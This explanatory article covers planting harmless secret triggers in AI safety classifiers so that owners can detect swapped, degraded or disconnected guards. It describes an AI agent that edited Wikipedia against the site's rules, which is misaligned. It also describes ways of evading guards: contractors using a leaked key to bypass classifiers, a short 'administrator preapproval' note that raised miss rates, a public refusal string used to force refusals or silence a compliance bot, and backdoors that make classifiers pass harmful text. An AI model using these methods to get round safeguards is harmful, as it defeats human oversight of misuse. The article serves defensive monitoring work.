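# Benign triggers as tamper evidence for safety classifiers

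## Safety classifiers and the ways they can be swapped or degraded

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a machine-learning model that labels the inputs or outputs of another AI system as allowed or disallowed. Companies use these classifiers with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, to block requests such as those for help with a biological weapon. The classifier is usually separate from the model it guards, so someone can replace, weaken or disconnect it while the chatbot keeps working, and a user asking ordinary questions would have no way of telling.

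Benign triggers are one proposed remedy. A trigger is an input that a developer has trained a model to answer in a particular, unusual way. It is benign when the owner planted it and the response does no harm, such as flagging a meaningless string of characters as dangerous. The owner keeps the triggers secret and later sends them to the deployed system. If the unusual answers no longer appear, the component is probably not the one the owner trained. The set of trigger and response pairs is the model's fingerprint. The verifier is the party that sends the triggers and judges the answers, and the operator is the party that runs the deployed component. Researchers have mostly tried the method on image classifiers and on general-purpose language models whose makers wanted to prove ownership, so its value for safety classifiers is partly inferred from that work.

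### From a score to a decision

Classifiers can sit at several points around a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page (Anthropic, 2026) includes a plan from October 2024 with four layers. Access controls determine which safeguards apply to which users. Real-time classifiers examine the prompt and the reply, and the reply classifier updates its score as each token (a word or piece of a word) appears. Slower classifiers review the traffic afterwards, starting with a model that needs little compute and using a stronger one if the first finds something suspicious. The last layer is a procedure for handling new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

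Llama Guard 3 8B, an open-weight guard model from Meta, is a language model. It generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, the categories of harm that apply, as Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* page explains. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a score.

Most guards compute a score and compare it with a cut-off. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a study of guardrails for AI agents, Ray (2026) has the judge flag an action when the action's score *s* is at least a threshold *θ*. The miss rate is the probability that *s* < *θ* when the action is disallowed, and the false-block rate is the probability that *s* ≥ *θ* when it is harmless. Raising *θ* therefore blocks fewer harmless actions but misses more disallowed ones.

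Ray had 23 judges score 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents; 97 were legitimate tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. One judge was Gemma-2-9B, a general-purpose language model from Google. With its threshold set to keep misses below 10%, it missed 1.0% of the attackers' goals and blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. At those rates, 10 of every 1,000 disallowed requests would get through and 780 of every 1,000 harmless ones would not. A target of 20% moved the miss rate to 13.8%, or 138 in 1,000. Nothing in the model's weights had changed, only one number next to it. (With 35 attack items the estimate is loose, and the true miss rate at that setting could be as high as 26%.)

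Swapping the judge can also weaken a gate. In another of Ray's experiments, an agent ran through 949 episodes under each of several gates. With no gate, 45 attacks succeeded. A gate with a three-billion-parameter judge reduced that to 4, while one with a seven-billion-parameter judge reduced it only to 30, which was not a statistically significant drop. The gate with the larger judge intervened on 12% of calls, compared with 78% for the smaller one, and the agent finished 24% of its tasks instead of 18%. An operator who replaced the smaller judge with the larger one would therefore see fewer blocked calls and more finished work, so the weaker gate would look like an improvement by the measures a product team watches.

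A verifier needs a classifier's miss and false-block rates as a baseline for measuring a decline, but published scores do not always include both. Meta's results for its guard, on Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page, consist of a false positive rate, an F1 score (which combines precision with the share of harmful items caught) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Ray argues that developers should state both rates at the threshold they mean to use, because an area under a curve is compatible with many thresholds.

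### What can change

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its answers. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Retraining builds the model again, usually on new or enlarged data. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs fewer computing resources to run, but its answers change slightly. In distillation, a developer trains a new, generally smaller model to imitate an old one's outputs. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. A benign trigger is technically a backdoor too, but its response is harmless and the owner knows about it.

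Someone with white-box access can inspect the weights and the internal workings of a model. With black-box access one can only send inputs and look at what comes back. A verifier outside the operator's premises normally has black-box access, and would like to detect any of these changes:

1. The operator runs a different model. Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* page offers a sibling of Meta's guard with about an eighth of the parameters and the same style of output. It covers 13 categories of hazard; the larger model covers 14.
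2. The operator runs a compressed copy. Modular, a software company, lists a build of Llama Guard 3 8B in a format that stores roughly six bits per weight instead of the usual sixteen.
3. The operator runs a fine-tuned copy. This need not mean new weights throughout: Cloudflare's listing for the 8B guard includes support for LoRA, a technique that adds a small set of extra weights to a model and leaves the originals alone.
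4. Someone has moved the threshold.
5. Someone has altered the prompt or the wrapper, the software that passes text to the guard and turns its verdict into an action.
6. The operator sends part of the traffic to a substitute and the rest to the genuine model.
7. The system no longer calls the classifier at all.

Changes to the wrapper deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Ray added a 16-token note about "administrator preapproval" to the judges' input, and at a threshold of 0.5 the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in that test. Ray was concerned with an outside attacker, but a wrapper that inserted the same words would do the same damage. Wrappers also limit what a verifier can observe. The one in *Llama Guard*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, returns a label and the generated text but no score, so a guard could drift most of the way towards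 its threshold before any label changed. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, recommends retrying blocked requests on another model. If a wrapper does this, a verifier might receive a normal answer to a trigger that the classifier had caught.

A test can miss partial routing by chance. If an operator randomly diverts 5% of requests to a model without the triggers, all 20 triggers in a test will still reach the genuine model about 36% of the time (0.95^20), and the test will show no sign of the diversion.

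Owners make some changes to their classifiers deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes one example, in which the company revised its rules on allowed content with advice from experts, retrained the classifier on new data, and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research material while flagging far fewer harmless questions. Anthropic's 2024 plan also includes regular updates as new jailbreaks appear. People would soon ignore a verifier that raised an alarm at every such change, so either the verifier has to know which changes the owner authorised, or the owner has to plant the triggers again with each update.

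### Eleven months without a classifier

The last item on the list has already happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the company's biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so there was no record of flagged traffic to review.

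Anthropic afterwards had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, review every human message from the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. The harm was therefore probably slight, but Anthropic was less reassured about its own controls and wrote of "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

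As far as anyone has reported, the classifier itself was intact throughout, so inspecting its weights would have revealed nothing wrong. Triggers sent from an ordinary customer's account would also have worked, because the fault affected only one route into the system. A verifier would have had to send them from a contractor's account, where they would have failed on the first day. But detecting the missing classifier did not require secret triggers, since sending any plainly harmful prompt that the classifier was known to block would have revealed the problem too.

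The Next Web describes another incident on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 from an outside tip. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) comments that if someone claimed to have got around the company's classifiers, he would give good odds that they had avoided the classifiers altogether rather than found a jailbreak that worked against them. Two incidents at one company are weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere, but they do make a fault in how classifiers are connected to the model as plausible as a fault in the classifiers' weights.

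A missing classifier is also easy to overlook from outside. When Anthropic's classifiers stop a reply, the developer's software receives a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", and Anthropic warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss it. The same monitoring would not show that the refusals had ceased. A verifier must also distinguish these blocks from refusals that the guarded model writes as ordinary text, because a cautious model may refuse without any classifier.

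### Who might make the change

The careless operator has full control of the system and does not intend to deceive anyone. It can read any logs that exist and can change the weights, threshold, wrapper and routing, sometimes without realising it. Exemptions are a likely source of such accidents. In May 2025 Anthropic stated that it gives some users access to models whose output its classifiers do not restrict, and any such arrangement needs a setting that someone could apply to the wrong users. This operator is the easiest of the four to catch because it will not recognise a trigger or treat it specially.

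A cost-cutting provider charges a fee to run someone else's model. Cloudflare charges $0.484 per million input tokens for Llama Guard 3 8B. There is no sign that it serves a different model, but a less scrupulous host could run the 1B model at the 8B price and keep the difference. Researchers have built statistical tests to detect such substitutions. The provider has white-box access to the weights and sees every request, including the verifier's. It can make any of the changes listed, but it does not have the trigger list, and it has no reason to evade a test if doing so costs more than the swap saves.

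Tampering by insiders is harder to detect. An employee who can edit only a configuration file may still be able to exempt one account from screening. An employee on the right team may also know the triggers and the expected answers, and could send those 20 requests to the genuine model and all others elsewhere. The owner should therefore keep the list of triggers and answers away from the people who deploy the classifier.

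An outside intruder starts with the same black-box access as any customer and can change only the text they send. A stolen credential may let an intruder use a route with weaker screening, as the contractors' key did, without giving them any control over the classifier. Only an intruder who reaches the servers can replace files or edit the wrapper. That intruder can see and do roughly what the provider can, but has less time and a greater need to stay unnoticed.

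### A guard model with 20 triggers

Tamper resistance means putting up barriers against insiders and intruders. Anthropic's 2024 plan, for example, limits standing access to model weights through multi-person approval and mandatory code review, and allows only authorised software to run on staff machines. Tamper evidence shows that a component has been changed but does not prevent the change. The decoys in the same plan, such as fake model weights, are an example because they reveal an intruder who touches them. Benign triggers are also tamper evidence, and they reveal a swap only when somebody next sends them and checks the answers.

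Suppose a company owns a guard model of about eight billion parameters and pays a hosting firm to run it. Before handing the model over, the company trains it to label 20 meaningless strings "unsafe". A small team that has no part in deployment keeps the list and acts as verifier. Every day it sends the 20 strings from ordinary customer accounts, mixed in with normal requests, and counts how many are flagged, much as administrators check an antivirus scanner with the harmless EICAR test file. On the day of the handover, the count is 20. If it is still 20 the next morning, the host may still have moved the threshold or diverted a few requests in every hundred. A drop to 12 would mean that the model, or the route requests take to it, has changed. The team would then have to work out whether the host compressed the guard to save memory, fine-tuned it, or began sending part of the traffic to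 another model.

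## What a trigger test can show

If the hosted guard flags all 20 of its owner's strings, the verifying team could take that as support for three claims: the guard is connected to the traffic, it is the model the owner handed over, and it still catches harmful requests. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, for instance, were apparently intact while they were disconnected from the contractors' traffic. If a host secretly installed a better guard, the filter would be connected and effective but would not be the owner's. If the host only raised the threshold, the owner's model would still be connected but would let more harmful requests through.

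Two public test strings, one for antivirus scanners and one for Claude, show how far a pass supports each claim.

### The EICAR test file

In the early 1990s, members of CARO, an informal group of antivirus researchers, wrote a harmless 68-character string for scanners to treat as a virus. The European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR) published it. Users wanted to check that they had deployed their scanners correctly, or to see what an alert looked like, but researchers could not responsibly send them live viruses. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* likens testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector.

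The string is a working DOS program that only prints a line naming itself. Its makers used only characters that anyone can type, so that a helpdesk worker could read it out over the telephone (Harley, Myers and Willems, 2010, *Test Files and Product Evaluation*). Most scanners flag it, although they aren't required to.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016) is the industry's guidance on interpreting the result. It treats the file as an installation check and excludes it from tests of how well a product detects real malware. This is because vendors add a rule to detect the file by one exact sequence of characters, whereas scanners find most real malware by its general features or behaviour, and the file doesn't test those methods.

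Abrams (1999) writes in *Giving the EICAR Test File Some Teeth* that a scanner with four-year-old virus signatures would flag the string but probably miss every macro virus. He also knew of a product that kept the EICAR signature in a separate file, so it could have lost all its other signatures and still passed. A pass does not identify the product either. Harley and his co-authors knew of no fake antivirus program that flagged the string, but said they would not be surprised to find one.

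So the EICAR file supports only the claim of connection, and only for the route the file took. To learn which routes his scanners covered, Abrams renamed the file with different extensions, put it inside compressed archives and embedded it in documents. One scanner skipped some files when he started the scan from the right-click menu, regardless of the settings he chose. The owner of a guard model can test routes the same way, by sending triggers from every kind of account and through every product that is supposed to use the guard.

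AMTSO describes a variant, CloudCar, that comes closer to a trained trigger. It is a harmless file that only a vendor's remote service recognises. The product must flag the file when the network is connected and miss it when the network is disconnected, so a detection shows that the product reached the remote service. A trigger trained into a guard works the same way, provided nothing else in the system recognises the string. If the wrapper kept its own list of test strings, it could keep returning the right answers after someone had removed the guard.

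### Claude's refusal string

Anthropic documented a comparable string for developers who build on Claude. When a streaming classifier stops a reply, the application may be left with half a sentence and no explanation for the user. The string, a descriptive label followed by 64 hexadecimal digits, produced a refusal on demand, so developers could test how their software handled one without writing a prohibited prompt.

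The string also triggered a refusal when somebody else supplied it. Frichette's *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists retrieved documents, tool output and multi-user chats among the routes. A refused turn that stayed in the conversation history would block every later turn until the application removed it. Frichette also points out that a customer could use the string to stop a Claude-based compliance bot from reviewing the customer's own session, so a string for testing one safeguard could be used to bypass another. The blogger Aphyr, in *Blocking Claude*, described adding the string to every page of a blog to keep Claude from reading them. The security researcher morattisec reported that giving Claude a link to the documentation page and asking about it seemed to be enough to stop the conversation.

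A dispute on Wikipedia in March 2026 shows how easily people can misread a failed trigger. TomWikiAssist, an AI agent built on Claude, was editing articles against the site's rules. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent stopped responding after an editor used the trigger string. Days later another editor tried the string again, and the agent responded with a complaint about that editor's conduct. The editor searched the agent's code history and found that its operator had changed the code between the two attempts. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), a post on the agent's blog, reports that every scheduled run that fetched the talk page had failed without an error message, that the cause took twelve hours to find, and that the operator then made the software replace the string before Claude could read it.

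The agent still ran on Claude, and only the wrapper had changed. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reported that the killswitch had failed on the second attempt, and a reader with no other information could reasonably have doubted that the agent used Claude at all. Frichette lists the string as a way for outsiders to learn that a service runs on Claude. A refusal was good evidence that it did, but the absence of a refusal was much weaker evidence that it didn't.

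Frichette reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had changed the behaviour and the string no longer worked. Anthropic had also removed the string from *Streaming refusals* by then, and its current guide offers no replacement.

Public sources do not show whether Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the string or wrote an ordinary software rule to match it. Two observations are consistent with a rule, though a classifier trained on the exact string could also explain them. Aphyr found that the string worked on a web page only inside a tag for computer code, perhaps because the software that converts pages to text altered its punctuation elsewhere. In a coding session published on Traces, Claude carried on normally after reading the label without the digits. The difference affects what a refusal proved, because a rule in the surrounding software could have kept producing refusals after someone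 had replaced the classifier, whereas a response stored in the classifier's weights would probably have been lost.

### What secrecy adds

Anyone who knows a test string can arrange to pass the test. Spycar, a set of harmless programs that imitated spyware, was meant to check whether scanners recognised suspicious behaviour. AMTSO notes that vendors wrote signatures for the programs themselves, after which a pass no longer showed that the behavioural detection worked.

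If the triggers are secret, a host that has never seen the list can substitute another model, but that model will give the right answers only by chance. Even a guard that labelled half of all meaningless strings "unsafe" would flag 20 out of 20 unrelated ones only about once in a million attempts (0.5^20). A full score is therefore strong evidence that the model is the owner's or descends from it, and a public string cannot provide such evidence. A full score does not show that the weights are identical, since a compressed or fine-tuned copy may keep its triggers. Secrecy also prevents strangers from using the triggers to force refusals. However, customers can no longer run the check themselves, and each probe (one sending of a trigger) shows a string to the operator, who may learn to recognise it.

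A trigger test doesn't measure how well the guard works. To measure that, the verifier needs real examples of harmful and harmless requests, and more of them than a typical trigger list contains. If a guard catches all *n* independent harmful prompts in a test, its miss rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 harmful prompts without a miss, and gibberish triggers don't count toward that total.

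### How many probes a partial swap requires

The odds of catching a host that diverts only part of its traffic depend on the share *f* that it diverts and on how well the substitute imitates the guard. Let *q* be the probability that the substitute answers a trigger correctly, and assume for now that the genuine guard always does. A probe reveals the swap only if it reaches the substitute and the substitute gets it wrong, which happens with probability *f*(1 − *q*). The chance that *n* independent probes all miss the swap is

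(1 − *f*(1 − *q*))^*n*

If a tenth of the traffic is diverted to a substitute that is right 1% of the time, each probe has a 9.9% chance of revealing the swap. The chance that 29 probes all miss it is 0.901^29, or 4.9%, so 29 probes detect the swap about 95% of the time. The table gives the number of probes needed for the same detection rate in other cases.

| Share of traffic diverted | Substitute right 1% of the time | Right 50% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
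|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 | 29 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 5% | 60 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 302 | 598 | 2,995 |

The columns matter more for safety classifiers than for chatbots. If a chatbot is trained to answer a trigger with a particular odd sentence, a substitute is unlikely to produce that sentence by accident. A guard mainly answers "safe" or "unsafe", so a substitute that flags too much may well label gibberish "unsafe". The owner can estimate *q* before the handover by running the candidate strings through other guards, including the cheaper model from the same family that a host would be most tempted to use. The owner can then keep only the strings that those guards label "safe".

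### When to raise the alarm

The genuine guard will sometimes miss a trigger as well. The owner can discard strings that fail before the handover, but small numerical differences between machines may still change a borderline answer. If the guard misses 1% of its triggers, the chance of at least one miss in a batch of 29 is 1 − 0.99^29, or about 25%, even when the host is honest. A team that tested daily and treated every miss as tampering would accuse an honest host roughly twice a week.

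The alarm therefore needs a threshold of more than one miss. Under a 10% diversion to the substitute that is right 1% of the time, the expected miss rate per probe is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99, or 10.8%, compared with 1% for an honest host. The binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of misses in a batch, then yields these results:

| Probes | Alarm at | Honest batches that raise it | 10% diversions caught per batch |
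|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 misses | 1.7% | 65% |
| 29 | 1 miss | 25% | 96% |
| 29 | 2 misses | 3.4% | 84% |
| 57 | 3 misses | 2.0% | 95% |
| 70 | 4 misses | 0.5% | 95% |

Seventy probes with an alarm at four misses is a sensible choice for a daily test. It would produce a false alarm about twice a year and catch the diversion on the first day 95% of the time. An owner with only 20 strings can still detect a diversion that lasts several days by repeating the test daily. With an alarm at two misses, this smaller test would catch the diversion within three days about 96% of the time, provided each day's routing is random, but it would produce a false alarm roughly every two months.

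An alarm does not show what caused it. A compressed guard that has lost its responses to a tenth of its triggers produces nearly the same count of correct responses as an intact guard that receives nine tenths of the traffic. Resending the failed strings helps distinguish the two cases. If traffic is being diverted at random, most of the strings will work the second time, whereas a guard that has lost those responses will usually fail on the same strings again.

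### Control strings

A filter that flags everything would pass every test described so far. Its *q* in the formula is 1, so the verifier has a 100% chance of missing it, however many probes it sends. A cautious engineer might create such a filter by accident, by writing a wrapper that returns "unsafe" whenever it cannot reach the guard. That wrapper would score 20 out of 20 with the guard switched off.

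Spam filters have a test string much like EICAR's, and Apache SpamAssassin's *The GTUBE* asks developers to add a rule that recognises it. But O'Reilly's *Verifying SpamAssassin Operation* describes a test with two messages, one that the filter must catch and a control that it must let through. A control is an input that should get the ordinary result.

An everyday greeting is a weak control for a guard model because it would expose a filter that flags everything but not a substitute that flags all gibberish. The verifier also needs near-miss controls, which are strings that resemble the triggers in length and characters but that the genuine guard labels "safe". The strictest kind is a trigger with one character changed. The owner must test these controls on the guard before handing it over, since training on a trigger can also change how the guard labels similar strings. If a substitute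 flags 10% of the controls, using 29 of them gives about a 95% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.9^29). The controls need their own alarm threshold for the same reason the triggers do.

The history of the EICAR test file shows how loose matching can be exploited. The original definition required the file to start with the 68-character string but set no limit on what followed. Someone then used a construction kit to make a worm that began with the string, and many scanners reported it as the harmless test file. In 2003 EICAR tightened the definition so that only blank characters may follow the string and the whole file may not exceed 128 characters. AMTSO therefore considers a scanner correct if it ignores an altered string. For a guard, this history is a reason to choose triggers that make it label a harmless string "unsafe". If the guard extends that label to similar inputs, it blocks some nonsense,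 whereas a guard trained to label a dangerous-looking string "safe" could let harmful text through in the same way.

A test can also lack a control showing that the trigger works when nothing blocks it. Clawdbot, an agent framework examined in the session on Traces, had code that removed Claude's refusal label from prompts. Its developers tested this code by sending the label with random digits and checking that Claude still answered "ok". If Claude reacted only to the documented digits, it would have answered "ok" even without the removal code, so the test could not have failed. To know that the test worked, the developers would have had to send the label with the documented digits once without the removal code and confirm that Claude refused.

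### Probes that are not independent

The arithmetic multiplies the probabilities for separate probes, which is valid only if one result does not help predict the next. Strings built on a common template break that condition. Suppose all 29 triggers consist of the same prefix followed by different digits, and a substitute has a 10% chance of flagging all strings of that form and a 90% chance of flagging none. If each trigger instead had an independent 10% chance of being flagged, a complete swap would have practically no chance of passing. With the shared template, it passes 10% of the time, and adding 2,900 more strings of the same form would not lower that rate.

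Triggers built from a template are also easier to remove. One rule in Clawdbot was enough to disable Claude's label, whatever digits followed it. An honest host could also break the whole batch by accident, with a software update that strips underscores but doesn't change the guard. An owner can reduce both risks by varying the length, alphabet and position of the strings.

How the verifier sends the probes also matters. If a host diverts a tenth of its accounts instead of a tenth of its requests, 29 probes from one account count as only one, and the chance of missing the swap stays at 90% or more. Probes in the same conversation can also affect each other. Because a refused turn blocks the turns after it, a trigger near the start could make every later trigger appear to work and every later control appear to fail.

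Trigger tests are harder to interpret when a service retries blocked requests on another model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes an optional feature that does this and can also send later turns of the conversation straight to the second model. If the classifier blocks a streamed request before any text appears, no event in the stream marks the switch, but the usage record at the end lists the models that handled the request. On a service like this, a verifier should start a new conversation for each string and read the usage record as well as the reply.

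## Training a harmless trigger into a model, and what it costs

An owner who wants a guard to flag 20 meaningless strings adds them to its training data with the label "unsafe". Models usually learn such pairs within minutes. Keeping the training from changing a model's other answers is harder, and researchers disagree about how well current methods do this.

### The training objective

Training reduces a model's loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the desired ones. For a classifier, the usual loss on one example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label. Suppose a guard gives a meaningless string a 2% probability of being unsafe, and its owner wants it to answer "unsafe". The loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. If training raises the probability to 99%, the loss falls to about 0.01.

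Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, a benchmark for helpful uses of backdoors, express the owner's goal as making this sum as small as possible:

(average loss on ordinary examples) + *λ* × (average loss on trigger examples)

The ordinary examples preserve the model's existing behaviour, the trigger examples teach it the new response, and *λ* sets how much weight the trigger examples get. At *λ* = 0, the model never learns the new response. If *λ* is very large, the model may memorise the trigger examples and do worse on ordinary inputs.

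Many developers set *λ* implicitly through their mix of examples. If they train on 8 trigger examples and 120 others and weight every example equally, they are in effect setting *λ* to 8/120, or 1/15. With equal numbers of each, *λ* is 1.

### A recipe with eight triggers

Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, give a complete recipe. They were reproducing Instructional Fingerprinting, a method that lets the publisher of a language model show later that someone else's model descends from it. They used Llama 2 7B, a general-purpose model from Meta, and proceeded as follows:

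1. They generated eight secret strings from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random entries in the model's vocabulary.
2. They put each string into a fixed template that asks the model to decrypt a message and mentions a fingerprint. The correct reply was always the Japanese word for "hedgehog".
3. For each trigger they made a near miss with the reply "The fingerprint is a random message."
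4. They added 112 ordinary instructions with normal answers from FLAN, a public training collection.
5. They trained all of the model's weights on these 128 examples, going through the set three times. This took less than a minute on three graphics processors.
6. They sent each trigger to the trained model and checked that the reply matched the expected word exactly.

All eight triggers worked. The near misses were meant to teach the model to respond only to the exact strings, but later tests showed that eight near misses were not enough.

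### From image classifiers to language models

The idea began with companies that sell image classifiers and want to recognise stolen copies. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) collected 100 abstract images, gave each a random label such as "automobile", and added two of them to every batch of training data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting classifier labelled 93.8% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 93.4% for one trained without triggers. It gave the planted label to all 100 abstract images. The unmarked classifier matched 7% of those labels by chance, and 1% on a similar dataset with 100 classes. With only two labels, as in a safety classifier, chance matches would be far more common.

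*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the technique from image classifiers to earlier language models and then to large generative ones. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that generative models struggled to associate short triggers, such as the rare token "cf", with a response, and that further training easily erased the link. Longer strings inside an instruction worked better. Their original recipe used ten triggers and five ordinary examples for each, 60 examples in all. It marked a 13-billion-parameter model in under a minute on one processor, while an earlier method that altered about 14,000 examples could have taken 280 minutes.

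The wording around the string also mattered. When Xu and colleagues trained all the weights on a bare string followed by the word "FINGERPRINT", the models' scores on standard tests fell sharply. The models scored higher with a string inside a short dialogue, and with a loss that counted only the reply. They attribute the drop to training the model to predict the random string as well, which teaches it noise. A guard whose training loss counts only the label already avoids part of this problem. *EverTracer* (2025) tests a newer fingerprinting method alongside the dialogue form of Instructional Fingerprinting, the form that activates more reliably.

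In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024), Russinovich and Salem build triggers from either random strings or natural questions. A cryptographic hash selects the answer to each question, so an owner cannot pick answers afterwards to suit a model they want to claim. Natural questions are also useful for tamper evidence, because an operator reading the logs would find them harder to recognise as triggers than random strings. But if the owner trains a guard to flag an ordinary sentence, the guard will block any customer who happens to write it.

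### Activation rates in Backdoor4Good

*Backdoor4Good*, published in March 2026, tested four general-purpose chat models on four tasks. With the trigger present, the model had to refuse harmful requests, name its makers, adopt a friendly style, or give medical answers it otherwise withheld. For each task, the researchers trained the models on 200 trigger examples and 200 ordinary ones, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives the share of test prompts that produced the trained response, first with the trigger and then without it.

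| Model | Refusal | Naming its makers | Style | Medical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 94% / 2% | 82% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% / 2% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 2% | 100% / 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Naming the makers is the task closest to a fingerprint, and it worked perfectly on all four models. Training took between two and just over four minutes. On Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, as few as ten trigger examples worked nearly as well as 200, and varying the trigger's length from 5 to 30 tokens made little difference.

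A guard would be harder to train because it has to learn 20 different strings, whereas the model in each of these tasks learned one trigger from many examples. The researchers also put their triggers in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator writes. The guard's triggers have to work in the text it classifies, because that is usually all a verifier can supply when testing a hosted guard from a customer account.

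The researchers report little damage to the models' general abilities, but some of their evidence is weak. On RTE, a test with two possible answers per question, every trained model scored exactly 50%, the score expected from guessing, so the test could hardly have revealed a loss. On a sentiment test, Qwen2.5 scored between 72% and 86% depending on which task it had learned, so at least one of the four kinds of training must have changed its score.

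### Checking that a provider did the fine-tuning

Customers can also plant triggers to check whether a provider has fine-tuned a model as agreed. A business might pay a provider to fine-tune a model on its data and receive only access to the result. The provider could save money by skipping the training and serving the original model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check for this called vTune. This is close to tamper evidence, because the customer uses triggers to verify a service rather than to prove ownership.

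The customer copies a few examples from the dataset, adds a trigger phrase to the end of each prompt and a signature phrase to the start of each answer, and shuffles the altered copies into the data. A language model writes both phrases in the style of the dataset so they do not stand out. When the provider returns the trained model, the customer sends it about ten of the altered prompts and counts the replies that begin with the signature.

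Zhang and colleagues tried this on seven datasets with between 7,200 and 87,400 examples. They usually altered about 0.5% of the examples. With Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, the signature appeared in 61% to 100% of replies, depending on the dataset. With Llama 2 7B the range was 36% to 100%, and the lowest figure came from summaries of Japanese news. They also tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service on two of its models. Every signature appeared, so OpenAI had evidently trained on the data.

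They underestimate the chance of cheating, but their conclusion still holds. For a dataset of recipes, they report a probability of about 2 × 10^−45 that a provider could pass by guessing the signature. That calculation treats the 50 altered examples as separate guesses, five of which must succeed. But all 50 share one signature, so a provider who guessed it once would pass every time. Their figure implies that the chance of one correct guess is about 6 in 100 billion, which is still negligible.

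The shared signature also makes it easier for a provider to pass the test without doing all the training. Gemma 2B learned the recipe signature from five altered examples, even in a dataset of 100,000. A provider who trained on a random tenth of a 10,000-example dataset would see about five of its 50 altered examples, which might be enough to pass the whole test. A pass therefore shows that the provider trained on some of the data but, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, not that it ran the promised number of training steps, or adjusted all the weights when the customer had paid for that.

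### Which way a guard's trigger should point

For the guard with 20 strings, the trigger examples are the strings, each labelled "unsafe". The ordinary examples are harmful and harmless requests with their correct labels, plus many near misses labelled "safe". A study Anthropic published in April 2026 found that a small, near-constant number of examples was enough to plant a trigger in a safety classifier.

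If the guard also names a category of harm, as Llama Guard 3 does, the owner can train each string to produce a particular category. A substitute that flags all gibberish but picks among 14 categories at random would match the expected one once in 14 tries on average. Checking the category helps only if the wrapper passes it to the verifier.

The owner should always train the guard to flag something harmless and never to pass something harmful. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of deliberately backdoored models, includes classifiers trained the opposite way, so that a trigger makes them label a harmful message "safe". An owner who planted such a trigger for testing would have built a way around the filter. An employee with the list or a host who noticed the trigger in the logs could use it. Loose matching of the kind the EICAR worm exploited could also let other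 harmful text through.

If a trigger makes the guard flag a harmless string, someone who learns the string can force refusals, as people did with Claude's public test string. The trigger can also misactivate and block innocent text. Neither fault lets a dangerous request through. Training the guard to call a meaningless string "safe" might avoid both faults, but it would be useless as a test because many other guards would give the same answer.

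The guard's real decisions should also not depend on the trigger. In *Backdoor4Good*'s refusal task, the model refuses harmful requests when the hidden trigger is in the system prompt. In one example, a user asks for an app to evade speed cameras, and the model complies when the trigger is absent. A careless change to the wrapper could therefore remove the protection along with the trigger. A guard whose trigger training only taught it to flag 20 unusual strings would still catch harmful requests even if it stopped flagging those strings.

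### The effect on ordinary performance

Li and Kim judge hidden triggers by six properties:

- Effectiveness: the trigger reliably produces the response.
- Harmlessness: without the trigger, the model performs as well as before.
- Persistence: the response survives later updates to the model.
- Efficiency: planting the trigger takes little data and computing time.
- Robustness: similar inputs do not set off the response, and attackers cannot easily bypass it.
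- Reliability: the scheme does not create new risks once people use it, such as a rival adding a second fingerprint and claiming the model.

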